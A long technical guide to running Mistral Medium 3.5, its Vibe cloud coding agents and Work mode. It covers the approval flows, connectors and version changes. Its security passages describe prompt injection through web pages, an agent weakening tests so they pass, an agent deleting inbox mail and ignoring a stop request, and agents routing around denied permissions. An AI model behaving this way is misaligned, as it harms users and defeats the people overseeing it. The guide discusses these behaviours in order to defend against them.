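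mbehr90 went further and reduced every layer's weights to 4 bits. This version solved 247 of 250 school mathematics problems, against 248 for Mistral's 8-bit weights. The problems were too easy to reveal a subtle loss. On four H100s, it wrote 78 tokens per second for one user instead of 66. With 32 requests at once, the 8-bit weights produced 1,682 tokens per second, over half of what the cards' bandwidth allows. The AMD cards in vLLM's test reached only about a fifth, so hosting costs based on that test may be too pessimistic for H100s.

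The same user found a bigger problem with images. Mistral's 8-bit weights answered only 51.4% of questions about diagrams correctly, while mbehr90's own 8-bit version scored 78.4%. Given a photo of two cats, the official version responded with a request to upload an image. mbehr90 blames a fixed scale for the numbers passed between layers, which suits text but cuts off the larger values that images produce. NVIDIA's baseline scored normally on image questions, so the fault may depend on the hardware or the version of vLLM. Anyone who serves the official weights should test them with a few pictures.

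Other claims about quality are anecdotes. RecViking calls a 6-bit file "near-lossless" but gives no scores. *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B NVFP4* reports a noticeable improvement in informal tests after the 4-bit version was prepared with 256 sample texts instead of 20. flukethoughts tested a 4-bit version of a fine-tuned model on a very small sample, counting four stray foreign characters in two pieces of creative writing at a temperature of 0.9, and none at 0.8 with a filter against unlikely tokens.

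There seem to be no published measurements of Medium 3.5 below 4 bits, although Unsloth lists a 3-bit version for machines with 64 GB. Results from other models are a poor substitute because they vary. kaitchup's *Lessons from GGUF Evaluations* notes that Llama 3.1 8B got noticeably worse at 4 bits while Qwen2 held up well. A team that needs the 3-bit version should compare it with the API on its own tasks before relying on it.

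### Symptoms, causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning trace | The request leaves out `reasoning_effort`, or the application reads the wrong field | Send the puzzle with "high" and print the whole reply |
| Reasoning mixed into the answer | The server started without the reasoning parser | Look for `--reasoning-parser mistral` in the start command |
| Tool calls arrive as plain text | The tool parser is missing, or automatic tool choice is off in vLLM | Restart with the tool options and try one calculator call |
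| Answers get worse in long sessions | Old `config.json` or GGUF, a program that ignores YaRN, or an application that drops earlier reasoning traces | Inspect the YaRN entry, then run the hidden-fact test |
| Long sessions stop with an error | Vibe's summary threshold is above the server's limit | Compare `auto_compact_threshold` with `--max-model-len` |
| Slow output | Too many users, few accepted drafts, or weights that have spilled out of GPU memory | Time one short request on an idle server, with and without EAGLE |
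| The model ignores images | Text-only mode, a missing vision file for a GGUF, or the scaling fault in the 8-bit weights | Ask for a description of a simple photo, then try another version of the weights |
| Gibberish from a GGUF | CUDA 13.2, a version of NVIDIA's GPU software that Unsloth warns against | Check the CUDA version and change it |

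## Delegating coding work to Vibe's cloud agents

Vibe's command-line tool can use a team's own server, but Vibe's cloud agents run only on Mistral's machines and use a model that Mistral serves. On 28 May 2026, a month after launching the agents, Mistral added a web interface for them called Vibe Code Web.

Upgrading a software library is a typical job. Suppose a company's billing service uses version 1.4 of SQLAlchemy, a Python library for working with databases, and has to move to version 2.0. Version 2.0 drops `engine.execute()`, a shortcut that the service calls in 30 places. The shortcut also saved changes automatically, but in 2.0 the code has to commit them.

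### Starting the job

On the web, the developer opens the Code tab in Vibe, creates a project from one or more repositories with the same GitHub owner, and clicks "New session", as Mistral's *Get started with Vibe Code Web* describes. On the command line, starting a prompt with `&` sends the task to the cloud and returns a link to follow its progress. At launch, developers could also describe the task in Le Chat and get a finished branch or a draft pull request.

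Mistral's *Vibe Code Web for Slack* recommends stating the goal, the constraints, the tests to run and the kind of result wanted. For the upgrade, the prompt could be:

```
& Upgrade SQLAlchemy from 1.4 to 2.0.
Goal: the service runs on 2.0 and behaves as before.
Constraints: change no other dependency. Ask before editing any test.
Validation: run the files in tests/db one at a time.
Output: open a PR if they pass; otherwise summarise what fails.
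```

The constraint on tests is there because the agent can edit the tests that check its own work. SWE-Bench Verified avoids this problem by hiding its tests from the model.

### From sandbox to merged change

The job then goes through these steps, most of which come from Mistral's *Sessions*:

1. Mistral creates a sandbox for this session alone, with Linux, a shell, Git and the common programming languages.
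2. The agent clones the repository on the branch that the developer chose.
3. It works in a loop, reporting each command and edit, until it finishes, needs an answer or reaches a limit. Here it would install SQLAlchemy 2.0, replace the 30 calls and run the tests.
4. If something is unclear, it asks and waits. It might find a second package that works only with version 1.4, and ask whether it may upgrade that too.
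5. It pushes a branch and opens a pull request that summarises the work.
6. A person reviews the change on GitHub and merges it, under the same rules as for any other contributor.
7. Mistral deletes the sandbox when the session ends. The branch and the pull request stay on GitHub.

After the agent opens the pull request, the developer can paste in a reviewer's comment or the output of a failed check, and the agent continues in the same session and sandbox. But a session stays open for at most three hours without a reply, and nobody can resume it once the sandbox is gone. If a reviewer comments the next morning, the developer will probably need to start a new session on the same branch, which will have the code but not the earlier conversation.

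Mistral's *Teleport from CLI to web* gives a more awkward limit of 30 seconds per command. Many test suites take several minutes, so the sample prompt has the agent run one test file at a time and leaves the full suite to the project's continuous integration (CI), the automated checks that run after each push. Mistral's suggested settings for a self-hosted model allow 20 minutes per command. Its general list of session limits doesn't include the 30-second limit, so sessions started on the web may have a different one.

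### Moving a running session to the cloud

A developer who starts the upgrade on a laptop and then needs to leave can type `/teleport` to move the session into a cloud sandbox. Version 2.14.1 of the tool also made the command available in other code editors, according to NewReleases' *pypi mistral-vibe 2.14.1*.

The cloud session starts from the current branch and commit and includes uncommitted changes. If the branch has commits not yet on GitHub, Vibe asks before pushing them and cancels the move if the developer refuses.

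Mistral's accounts differ on what happens to the conversation. At launch, Mistral AI promised that the session's history, task state and approvals would carry over. According to the more detailed teleport guide, Vibe summarises the conversation first. A summary can lose a detail such as "leave the reports table alone", so it is sensible to repeat important constraints after the move.

According to the guide, `/teleport` can move a session from the terminal to the cloud but not back. The developer can still fetch the agent's branch with Git and continue locally, but without the conversation. Mistral's *Vibe gets to work* (2026) instead described the command as moving sessions between the terminal and the cloud, and reviewers repeated this.

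Teleport has four requirements:

- an API key tied to a Pro, Team or Enterprise account
- the Mistral GitHub App, installed on the repository
- a local Git repository that is linked to GitHub and has a branch checked out
- a session that uses a model served by Mistral's API

The last requirement excludes a self-hosted copy of Medium 3.5, even though the weights are the same. The cloud session calls Mistral's hosted model, and the sandbox cannot reach the developer's machine. The user can switch models with `/model` and then teleport, but this sends the code and conversation to Mistral, which a company that self-hosts for confidentiality will want to avoid.

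Such a company can build part of the service itself. Brethof AI's *Mistral Vibe CLI review* found that the command-line tool works without a Mistral account. The tool also has a mode for unattended runs, `vibe --prompt`, which Mistral's *Choose CLI, VS Code, web, or Desktop sessions* recommends for CI and automation. The company could run that command in its own containers, but it would have to provide its own isolation, job queue and pull requests.

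### What happens when a long job is interrupted

An agent that works for hours depends on many calls to a model and other services, any of which can fail. Mistral used its Workflows system, released as a public preview on 27 April, two days before the agents, to bring coding sessions into Le Chat.

Workflows provides durable execution by recording every completed step in an event history. Mistral explains that if the process running a job crashes, another process reads the history and continues from the last completed step. Workflows can also retry failed steps, with a delay between attempts. It is built on Temporal, an open-source project that Netflix and Stripe also use, according to Mistral's *Workflows for work that runs the business* (2026).

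Suppose each model call has a 0.5% chance of failing, independently of the others, and a single failure ends the job. The share of jobs that finish is then 0.995 to the power of the number of calls. Repeating each failed call once reduces the chance that a call fails for good to 0.0025%.

| Model calls in the job | Jobs that finish without retries | Jobs that finish with one retry per call |
|---|---|---|
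| 40 | 82% | 99.9% |
| 200 | 37% | 99.5% |

Real failures are less independent. If the API is down for an hour, an immediate retry fails too, so the delay between attempts matters.

A step interrupted by a crash has to run again, so it must be safe to repeat. Running the tests twice is harmless, but opening a pull request twice creates a duplicate.

Workflows can also wait for a person without using computing power. In Mistral's example, a shipping company's workflow checks customs documents, pauses until someone approves the release of the cargo, then continues. Workflows can run for months, so the three-hour wait in a coding session probably exists to avoid keeping idle sandboxes open.

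An agent's unfinished work can be lost even with durable execution. According to *Limits and lifecycle*, Mistral deletes the sandbox even when a session ends in an error, leaving only the branches and pull requests already on GitHub. For jobs lasting several hours, the prompt should tell the agent to commit and push after each stage.

### What the agent can reach

The agent works on GitHub with the developer's access token. According to Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions*, it can do only what both the developer's permissions and the Mistral GitHub App's permissions allow. If a developer can write to 50 repositories but has installed the App on one, the agent can change only that one. Developers can also give the App access to all repositories, including future ones, which is convenient but much riskier.

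Commits and pull requests appear under the developer's name. GitHub does not let people approve their own pull requests, so if a project requires an approving review, a colleague has to give it, which is a useful safeguard. However, the project's history may not show which changes an agent wrote unless the team labels them.

| Subject | Rule for cloud sessions |
|---|---|
| Outbound internet access | Available, with rate limits; users cannot restrict it to a list of approved sites |
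| Inbound internet access | None |
| The developer's computer | No access |
| Length of a session | At most 24 hours |
| Wait for a reply | At most 3 hours |
| Sessions per day (June 2026) | 100 on paid plans |
| Sessions at once | Depends on the plan |
| Kept afterwards | Branches, commits and pull requests; session history for a time that depends on the plan |
| Deleted afterwards | The sandbox, including any files the agent did not commit |

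Few developers will reach the limit of 100 sessions a day, because reviewing 100 pull requests at ten minutes each would take almost 17 hours.

The agent can install missing software during the session, but it has no access to a company's internal database, private network or special hardware. Mistral's *Sandbox environment* advises users to treat the sandbox like a CI job and give it only test credentials or ones with minimal rights.

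### Instructions hidden in files and web pages

A language model receives the user's request and the text it reads during the job in the same context window, and it cannot reliably tell which instructions come from the user. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions where an agent will read them.

During the SQLAlchemy job, the agent could encounter malicious instructions in several places. It may search the web for migration advice and find a page that contains instructions for AI agents to "check compatibility" by sending the project's settings file to a certain address. The same text could appear in an issue comment, a README or command output.

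Mistral's *Security* lists two protections: users can see every command and file change as the session runs, and GitHub's rules still apply to whatever the agent pushes. Mistral also advises users to keep tasks narrow, because this makes strange actions easier to notice.

These measures protect the main branch well, since a malicious change still has to get past a reviewer. They do much less to prevent theft, because a misled agent could send private source code to an outside server within seconds, before anyone opens the pull request. Watching the session would help only if the developer saw the command in time, and developers use cloud agents mainly so they can do something else meanwhile.

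A list of approved sites would block most of these routes, but Mistral did not offer one at the start of December 2026. Until it does, the best defence is to leave little worth stealing in the sandbox. The developer can install the App only on selected repositories, keep passwords and customer data out of them, and use test accounts for outside services. These precautions also limit the damage from a malicious package, whose installation script could run in the sandbox without misleading the model.

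Many projects run CI checks as soon as someone pushes a branch, before any review, and those checks may have access to secrets that the sandbox lacks. A misled agent could add a test that sends those secrets to an attacker. Teams should keep deployment passwords out of any check that runs on unreviewed code.

Willison (2026) came to a similar conclusion about coding agents in general, and now wants to run them without access to data or tools that could cause harm if someone triggers them in the wrong way. He was struck by how well the strongest models find ways through firewalls when they believe an instruction comes from a credible source. Medium 3.5 is weaker and may be less inventive at getting around a barrier, but that doesn't make it harder to mislead.

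### Which jobs to hand over

Mistral AI recommends the agents for restructuring modules, writing tests, upgrading dependencies, investigating CI failures and fixing bugs. It says this work takes "a developer's time without taking their judgment". These jobs suit an unattended agent because tests can check most of the result. In its Slack guide, Mistral advises against giving the agents broad architectural changes, vague requests such as "fix this", or anything that depends on local services or private networks.

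In Vals AI's test, Medium 3.5 completed only a third of the fixes that should take an engineer one to four hours, so a large upgrade is better split into several sessions, each with its own pull request.

Even a routine upgrade can take judgement. An agent might replace one of the old database calls like this:

```python
with engine.connect() as conn:
    conn.execute(insert_invoice)
```

The code runs without an error, but nothing commits the change, so SQLAlchemy discards the invoice when the connection closes. Using `engine.begin()` instead of `engine.connect()` would save it. A test would catch the mistake only if it looked for the invoice on a new connection, because the original connection still shows the invoice until it closes.

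### How failures show up in review

An agent under instructions to make the tests pass can do so by weakening them. In this example, it could move the check inside the first connection, change the expected number of invoices to zero or mark the test as skipped. All three produce a green tick on GitHub. The reviewer should therefore read the changes to the tests before the changes to the code. Two commands help, run on a clean local copy of the agent's branch:

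```
git diff --stat origin/main...HEAD
git restore --source origin/main -- tests/
```

The first lists every file the agent changed. The second restores the old tests so the reviewer can run them against the new code. Some tests may fail for good reasons, for example because they call `engine.execute()` directly, but each failure needs an explanation.

The list of files also shows unrelated edits. Real mistakes are easy to miss in an upgrade that reformats 200 files or updates six other packages. In the demonstration on Mistral's product page, Vibe fixes a security hole with a pull request that changes three files, adding 104 lines and deleting 12. Mistral chose that example for marketing, but it is a good size to aim for. If the agent has changed much more than the task required, it is often quicker to close the pull request and start again with a narrower prompt than to sort the good edits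 from the rest.

A session that seems stuck may be waiting for an answer, which the session view shows as "Waiting for input", or it may have reached a time limit or lost its access to GitHub. In June, Mistral offered no way to stop a session, so an agent stuck in a loop could in principle have continued for 24 hours. By late November, Mistral's *Vibe* page stated that users could steer or stop the agent at any point. That page covers the whole product, so the claim may not apply to cloud sessions. A team can check by trying to stop a harmless cloud session first.

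### What users have reported

There seem to be no published figures on how many cloud sessions end in a merged pull request or how much time reviewers spend on them. The available accounts are individual impressions.

TechRadar's *Mistral Vibe review* is the closest thing to a test of the cloud agents. The reviewer asked for the outline of a simple API integration, and the agent wrote the code, tested it and prepared a draft pull request. The reviewer stepped in twice with further directions. This shows the process works from start to finish on an easy job, but the review does not assess the code's quality.

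The developer Jarek Sobiecki, quoted in InfoQ's *Mistral Adds Remote Agents and Work Mode to Le Chat*, found the new model noticeably better than Devstral 2 on configuration templates, a GitLab pipeline and end-to-end tests. Sobiecki did not mention cloud sessions.

*Mistral Vibe Coding Agent Review* (Ganglani, 2026) relays a less favourable account from a developer called Joeri, who gave the same tasks to Vibe's VS Code extension and Anthropic's Claude Code for a week. Joeri found the two about equal in conversation, but Vibe fell behind on most of the harder coding tasks. Joeri blamed the model rather than its ability to take in a large codebase. The comparison is second-hand, involves local sessions and does not identify Vibe's model. The review also claims that Vibe lacks subagents, although Mistral had announced them for the command-line tool in May.

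A team can soon collect better evidence by recording, for its first 30 sessions, whether it merged the pull request unchanged, merged it after corrections or closed it, and how many minutes the review took. The share of sessions with each outcome would have a standard error of up to nine percentage points, which is precise enough to tell a helpful service from one that mostly creates work.

### Compared with OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor

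Mistral started later than these three companies. In *Mistral Vibe gibt es jetzt als Desktop-App*, Cornelißen (2026) judges that by November Mistral had largely caught up with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude in features, but not in model quality.

According to the documentation, Anthropic's cloud agents can push only to the branch they are working on. Mistral relies instead on GitHub's branch protections, which a project has to switch on. Without them, only the agent's own behaviour keeps it from pushing to the main branch.

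Cloud agents cannot use a self-hosted model, so they gain little from the open weights and self-hosting that InfoQ sees as part of what sets Mistral apart. Cornelißen puts more weight on Mistral's base in Paris, which places it outside the US CLOUD Act, a law that can oblige American companies to hand over data stored abroad. But Mistral's documentation does not specify where the sandboxes are or how long Mistral keeps their data, and only Enterprise customers can get a contractual guarantee of where their data stays. The argument for choosing Mistral as a European company is therefore stronger for local sessions with a self-hosted model than for cloud agents.

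According to Cornelißen, Mistral trains on customers' data by default on the Team plan as well as Pro, and excludes only Enterprise from the start. Mistral's help page does not specify whether this covers coding sessions, so opting out before connecting a private repository is safest.

### The service in late 2026

The agents reached users more slowly than Mistral's announcements suggested. On 29 May, the day after the launch of Vibe Code Web, heise online's *Mistral Vibe* (2026) reported that the web version was not yet publicly available. Mistral had promised that developers could start sessions from Slack in June, but was still rolling this out in late November. That month, the teleport guide still described the cloud sandbox as a public preview.

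A desktop app for macOS and Windows followed in November. It shows local and cloud sessions side by side and gives each task in a repository its own working folder, so parallel jobs don't overwrite each other's files. A Linux version was still to come.

The Pro plan cost $14.99 a month and Team $24.99 per user. At API prices with caching, $14.99 would pay for about 17 coding jobs of the kind priced earlier. Mistral did not make clear how much work a subscription included. The Decoder's *Mistral rebrands LeChat as Vibe* found that Mistral described most limits only as multiples of an unpublished free allowance, and that Team had the same usage limits as Pro.

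It was also unclear which model ran the cloud sessions. The teleport guide specified Medium 3.5 for all of them, whatever model the developer used locally, although Mistral had deprecated Medium 3.5 at the end of October. According to the older page on limits, command-line users could keep the Mistral model they had selected, and by 5 December the product page showed Vibe running on Large 4. A team that tested the agents on Medium 3.5 should find out which model its sessions now use and repeat a few jobs before relying on the earlier results.

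## Letting Work mode act on email, calendars and documents

Work mode, which Mistral added to Le Chat on the day it released Medium 3.5, lets the model send emails to customers. These can't be taken back once sent, whereas a reviewer can reject a coding agent's pull request before it changes anything. The main safeguard is that the user approves each sensitive action just before it happens.

### Preparing for a meeting, step by step

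In Work mode, the model runs as an agent that keeps calling tools until the task is done, whereas in an ordinary chat the user decides what to do after each reply. Mistral AI built a new harness for this mode. It can run several tools at once and continue over many turns, including when a first attempt fails. If searches of a mailbox, a document store and the web take four seconds each, running them together takes about four seconds instead of 12.

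One of Mistral's examples is preparing for a meeting. Suppose an account manager types: "Write a one-page brief for Friday's meeting with the Delorme bakeries. Add it to the calendar event and email it to Inès." The run could go like this:

| Step | What Work mode does | Type of action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds two meetings with Delorme on Friday and asks which one the user means | Reads, then asks |
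| 2 | Takes the attendees' names from the event | Reads |
| 3 | Searches the mailbox for their messages, SharePoint for the contract and the web for news, all at once | Reads |
| 4 | Finds a mention of a late delivery and searches the mailbox again for the complaint | Reads |
| 5 | Drafts the brief in Canvas, Mistral's built-in editor | Writes, but only inside the assistant |
| 6 | Requests approval, then adds the brief to the calendar event | Asks, then writes |
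| 7 | Requests approval, then emails the brief to Inès | Asks, then writes |

According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, Work mode stops for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside service. The same page suggests pre-authorising common lookups so that the agent doesn't pause for each one. A new user may therefore see approval requests during the first four steps as well.

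Mistral's accounts conflict on whether the user approves a plan before the agent starts work. Mistral promised this in its post of 28 May 2026, but according to the documentation there is no such plan, and a to-do list appears while the agent is already working. Users can ask for a plan in the prompt, but nothing forces the model to wait for an answer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

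Work mode has a stop button, but Mistral doesn't guarantee that it will interrupt an action in time. If a request has already reached the outside service, it is safest to assume that it went through.

### Connectors that are on by default

Work mode cannot open a mailbox until the user has signed in to it, as Mistral's *Connect tools with Connectors* explains. After that, the agent chooses which connectors to use for each task. Previously, users had to select them manually.

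The default makes the brief better, because an account manager who had selected only the calendar and the contract would not have learned about the late delivery. But it also gives every task access to every connected service. The mailbox search could return a message about another customer's discount, and the model could copy the figure into the brief. The model would have read only what it was allowed to, and the request to email the brief would look normal. An attacker could cause the same leak deliberately by hiding instructions in an email, as can happen in coding sessions.

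Even read-only actions can disclose information. A web search, for example, sends its query to an outside service, and a query that combines the customer's name with "contract dispute" reveals more than most companies would want.

The short descriptions of the connectors leave out some of what they can do. Mistral describes the Outlook connector as reading and sending email, but the Gmail connector only as including email in chats. Yet its page on approvals gives sending email through Gmail as an example. The page also mentions changing SharePoint files, although the SharePoint connector's description covers only searching and opening them. The Functions tab in each connector's settings lists all its functions, divided into read-only ones and interactive ones, which change or send data.

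Mistral promises not to train its models on data that connectors retrieve, whatever the customer's plan, but it treats conversations that refer to this data as ordinary user content. If the model summarises a confidential email in its answer, that summary may therefore fall under the general training terms, so Pro and Team users should opt out of training before they connect a mailbox.

### What "Always allow" covers

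When Work mode requests approval, the user can choose Continue, Decline or Always allow. Continue approves one action, while Always allow approves the function for the rest of the session. If the account manager chooses Always allow for the email to Inès, the agent can then send any email to anyone without asking. The Functions tab has a toggle with the same name. That setting apparently lasts beyond the session, since Mistral advises users to revisit it periodically.

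*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents may look for another way to reach their goal after a user denies permission. An agent that is refused permission to email the brief might try to post it in Slack, which would be a separate request.

### How well people review what they approve

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests the kind of leak described above. In its example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent builds a file from the raw invoice rows and asks permission to send it. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so the problem is visible only in the earlier steps.

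The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four designs.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
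| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The difference between the last two designs could be due to chance, but more information clearly helped. Work mode's approval requests seem closest to the second design, since Mistral tells users to check the recipients, subject and content. Users can get most of the information in the third design by opening the earlier tool calls, which show what the agent searched for and what results it got. In the study this took about 15 seconds more per request, which is reasonable for anything sent outside the company.

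Yan had 113 people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions. They did worst on the one that seemed helpful, with 30 of 34 approving a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

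Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, and blocked fewer of the unwanted actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when asked, they approved 133 of 199 unwanted actions. Their "never" rules stopped all 31 unwanted actions they covered. If nobody needs the agent to delete email, switching that function off is therefore safer than relying on someone to decline a deletion.

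*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the lowest detection rate, 13.6%. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and replaced one approval request in each with a clearly dangerous command. The share of testers who blocked it fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result because it was promoting an automated reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful.

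These studies differ in how often something was wrong. Half of the requests were unsafe in the first study and seven of 18 in the second, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. Office work is more like Anthropic's test in this respect, so the low rate in that test is a useful warning even though the task was coding.

Suppose an employee answers 20 approval requests a day, 220 working days a year, and one request in 200 is wrong. That makes 22 wrong requests a year. The employee would approve about nine of them at Yan's detection rate and about 19 at Anthropic's.

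Fatigue is a likely reason. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files. In 80 of these reports, agents acted without review, sometimes because users had turned off approvals to avoid hundreds of requests per session. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticises the commercial agents it reviewed for relying on repeated approval, often with an AI reviewer as the only alternative.

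People may review plans more carefully than individual requests. Anthropic found that its users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of individual requests. Plans may need more changes, but the difference is a good reason for Mistral to add the sign-off it promised in May.

### What administrators can control

An organisation can leave fewer decisions to tired users. Mistral's *Bringing more control over your connectors* (2026) announced the most useful controls for this on 24 June, including an option to block every function that writes data.

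| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Allowed, Restricted or Blocked | Gives a workspace all of a connector's tools, only selected ones or none |
| Individual tools | Switches off a single function, such as deleting files, for a workspace or the whole organisation |
| Different rules for each workspace | Lets finance, for example, use internal data without access to the open web |
| Shared connections for Slack and GitHub | Let members use these services without signing in individually |
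| Setup of Google Drive and SharePoint | Prevents users from connecting these services until an administrator has set them up |

Shared connections need particular care because members who never chose to connect anything can use them. Mistral's *Connectors* recommends using them for shared bot access and using separate credentials when someone needs a specific account.

Connectors also follow the permissions in the original service, so the agent shouldn't be able to open a file that the user can't. But many companies have old folders that too many people can read, and an agent that searches everything will find them even though employees rarely do. Administrators should check the sharing settings before they connect a document store.

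These controls determine which tools can run, but each user makes their own "Always allow" choices. An administrator should block any function the company never wants an agent to use.

### A first roll-out

1. **Start with read-only access.** Create a trial workspace for five to ten people, connect a calendar and one document store, and restrict both to functions that only read. Add email once these work well.
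2. **Choose a few tasks.** Good candidates are a meeting brief, a summary of one project's unread email, and a list of deadlines from a set of minutes. The people in the trial should know the material well enough to notice mistakes. Mistral's *Get started with Work* recommends that a prompt state the result, the sources, the audience and any limits on length or format.
3. **Check the tool calls.** For each run, open every call and note whether the agent used the right source, read anything it didn't need, or put something in the result that the source doesn't support. After 60 runs without an unwanted call, the true rate could still be as high as 5%, by the same 3/n rule as for safety tests.
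4. **Allow one type of writing.** Begin with something easy to undo, such as creating an event without guests in the user's own calendar. Leave sending and deleting blocked, and require approval each time.
5. **Test the reviewers.** Using test accounts, set up a task in which the agent will propose the wrong recipient or attach the wrong file, and count how many people decline. If most approve it, more write access will do more harm than good.
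6. **Add sending last.** Allow it only for tasks that have gone well, and have someone read the whole message before it goes to a customer.

Scheduled tasks should stay read-only for longer. Work mode can run a prompt daily, weekly or monthly, and a run may start when nobody is there to review a request.

### From Le Chat to Vibe

When Mistral renamed Le Chat as Vibe on 28 May 2026, users kept their accounts, plans and conversations, according to Mistral's *Le Chat is now Vibe*. The old assistant remained as a Chat mode beside Work and Code, but Mistral announced at the same time that it would soon close Chat.

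heise online tried the new version the next day and found that Work mode, which had required a paid plan in April, was also available to free users. Its connectors worked alongside skills, which are reusable instructions for a type of task. The two did not always work together. A skill for writing internal company messages offered templates but could not fetch information from the connected services.

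Mistral has merged Chat and Work into one interface, where users switch between "fast" for quick replies and "think" for longer work with tools. It moved accounts in phases from 14 September, starting with the Free, Pro and Team plans. Mistral says Enterprise customers have six months to move, and their administrators can choose the date.

In the process, skills replaced custom agents from Chat, saved memories moved to a Knowledge Base, and the tool for running code became a sandbox for paying customers. A team that built its own agents in Chat has to recreate them as skills and test them again.

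### A lasting change in Mistral's answers

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) examined how stable chatbots' opinions are for an ordinary user. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev put the same questions to Mistral's assistant, Gemini Flash, Claude Sonnet and two settings of Claude Opus. His Mistral account happened to move while he was questioning the assistant every day.

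The chatbots scored 40 actions by recent US presidents from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country, and 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5. For each score, they also gave a confidence rating from 1 to 5 and a comment of up to 100 characters. Vasilyev ran both sets of questions twice a day in fresh temporary chats, producing 16,500 judgments. The order of the items changed daily but was the same for both of a day's runs, so the difference between those runs shows how much a chatbot's answers vary when the prompt is identical.

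On 27 September, "incognito" mode in his Mistral account became "Temporary chat", and the next day the separate Think option disappeared. The answers also changed on the 27th and stayed different until the study ended.

| Daily average for Mistral | 13 to 26 September | 27 September to 12 October |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the scores for presidential actions, ignoring the sign | 3.20 | 2.50 |
| Confidence in those scores | 4.05 | 2.92 |
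| Score for the reforms | 3.80 | 3.16 |
| Confidence in the reform scores | 3.74 | 2.72 |
| Length of comments on presidential actions | 31 characters | 90 characters |
| Difference between two runs on the same day | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Distance from the other chatbots' average | 0.85 | 0.51 |

Chance cannot plausibly explain this. Confidence in the presidential scores, for example, was lower on every one of the 16 later days than on any of the 14 earlier ones. If the days were interchangeable, the probability of such a clean split in either direction would be 2 in 145 million.

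The new answers were more cautious, more consistent and closer to those of the other chatbots. The questions have no agreed answers, so these differences don't show that the new answers are better.

It is also unclear what changed behind the interface. Mistral's documentation listed its Magistral models as the ones behind the old Think mode, although the model card for Medium 3.5 lists Magistral in Le Chat among the models that Medium 3.5 replaced. Vasilyev found that Mistral did not state which model the new interface used. A different model could explain the step, but so could new instructions, tools or reasoning settings.

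The study covers one account and only English questions about US policy, so the size of the change may not carry over to office work. Claude Sonnet also answered differently on six days and Claude Opus on five, with no announcement to explain it, but both then returned to normal.

Even so, the study should concern anyone who uses the assistant for repeated judgments, such as rating suppliers or sorting complaints. A company that acted automatically on ratings with a confidence of 4 or more could have lost most of those ratings overnight. Because Mistral moved accounts in phases, two colleagues could also have received different answers to the same question on the same day.

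Work that needs stable behaviour should run through the API, with a named model and fixed settings, or on a company's own server, where the weights stay the same until someone replaces them. The server keeps behaviour stable for longer, because Mistral eventually retires models from its API.

Teams that stay with the assistant can at least detect such a change. Each week, they can ask the same 20 typical questions twice, in fresh chats and in the same order, and save the answers with the date and the fast/think setting. If this week's answers differ from last week's much more than the two runs within a week differ from each other, something has probably changed. Enterprise administrators who have not yet moved to the merged interface should run the questions just before and just after they move.

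## Moving applications onto Medium 3.5 and off it again

Developers who built on Medium 3 had to move to Medium 3.5 in the summer of 2026. By the end of October, Mistral was directing new projects to Large 4. Developers can therefore rely on a model's API name for stable behaviour only for a limited time and at certain stages.

### From preview to retirement

Mistral AI's *Model lifecycle policy* divides the life of a model on its API into five stages.

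| Stage | Meaning | Silent updates | Notice before retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs | Experimental, not for production | Yes | 1 month |
| Public preview | Nearly final | Yes | 1 month |
| General availability | Stable and ready for production | No | 6 months |
| Deprecated | Still works, but is due to retire | No | Already running |
| Retired | Requests fail with a 404 error | | |

In a silent update, Mistral changes the model behind a name without announcing it. A team that tests a preview one week may deploy a different model the next, and its test results would no longer apply.

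Large 4, for example, changed a lot after its preview of 6 October. Mistral trained it for three more weeks and replaced the "none" reasoning setting with "low". According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight*, the model's score on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 28% to 41%, while it used 30% fewer output tokens. The preview's list price was $1.36 per million input tokens and $4.18 per million output tokens, with half off for two weeks. The later price of $0.70 and $2.10 is close to the discounted one. Mistral announced the new version, but its rules for previews did not require it to.

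Medium 3.5 also started as a public preview, and Mistral's pages give no end date for it. The company's changelog records general availability for OCR 4.1 and GLM 5.3 but not for Medium 3.5. The lifecycle policy does use `mistral-medium-3-5` as an example in a table of names for generally available models, so the model was probably generally available when Mistral wrote the page. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Agentic AI News* dates general availability to 5 May 2026, but it also dates the preview to 3 May, four days after the actual launch, so its dates are weak evidence. Teams that tested the model through the API in its first weeks should repeat their tests before relying on the results.

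Applications can also change models because of the name they use:

| Name in the request | Model it selects |
|---|---|
| `mistral-medium-latest` | The newest generally available Medium model |
| `mistral-medium-3` | The newest version within generation 3 |
| `mistral-medium-3-5` | Medium 3.5 only |

Under these rules, the second name switches to Medium 3.5, which costs 3.75 times as much per token, even though the name looks like a fixed reference to Medium 3. Only the third name keeps the same model and price when a new version comes out.

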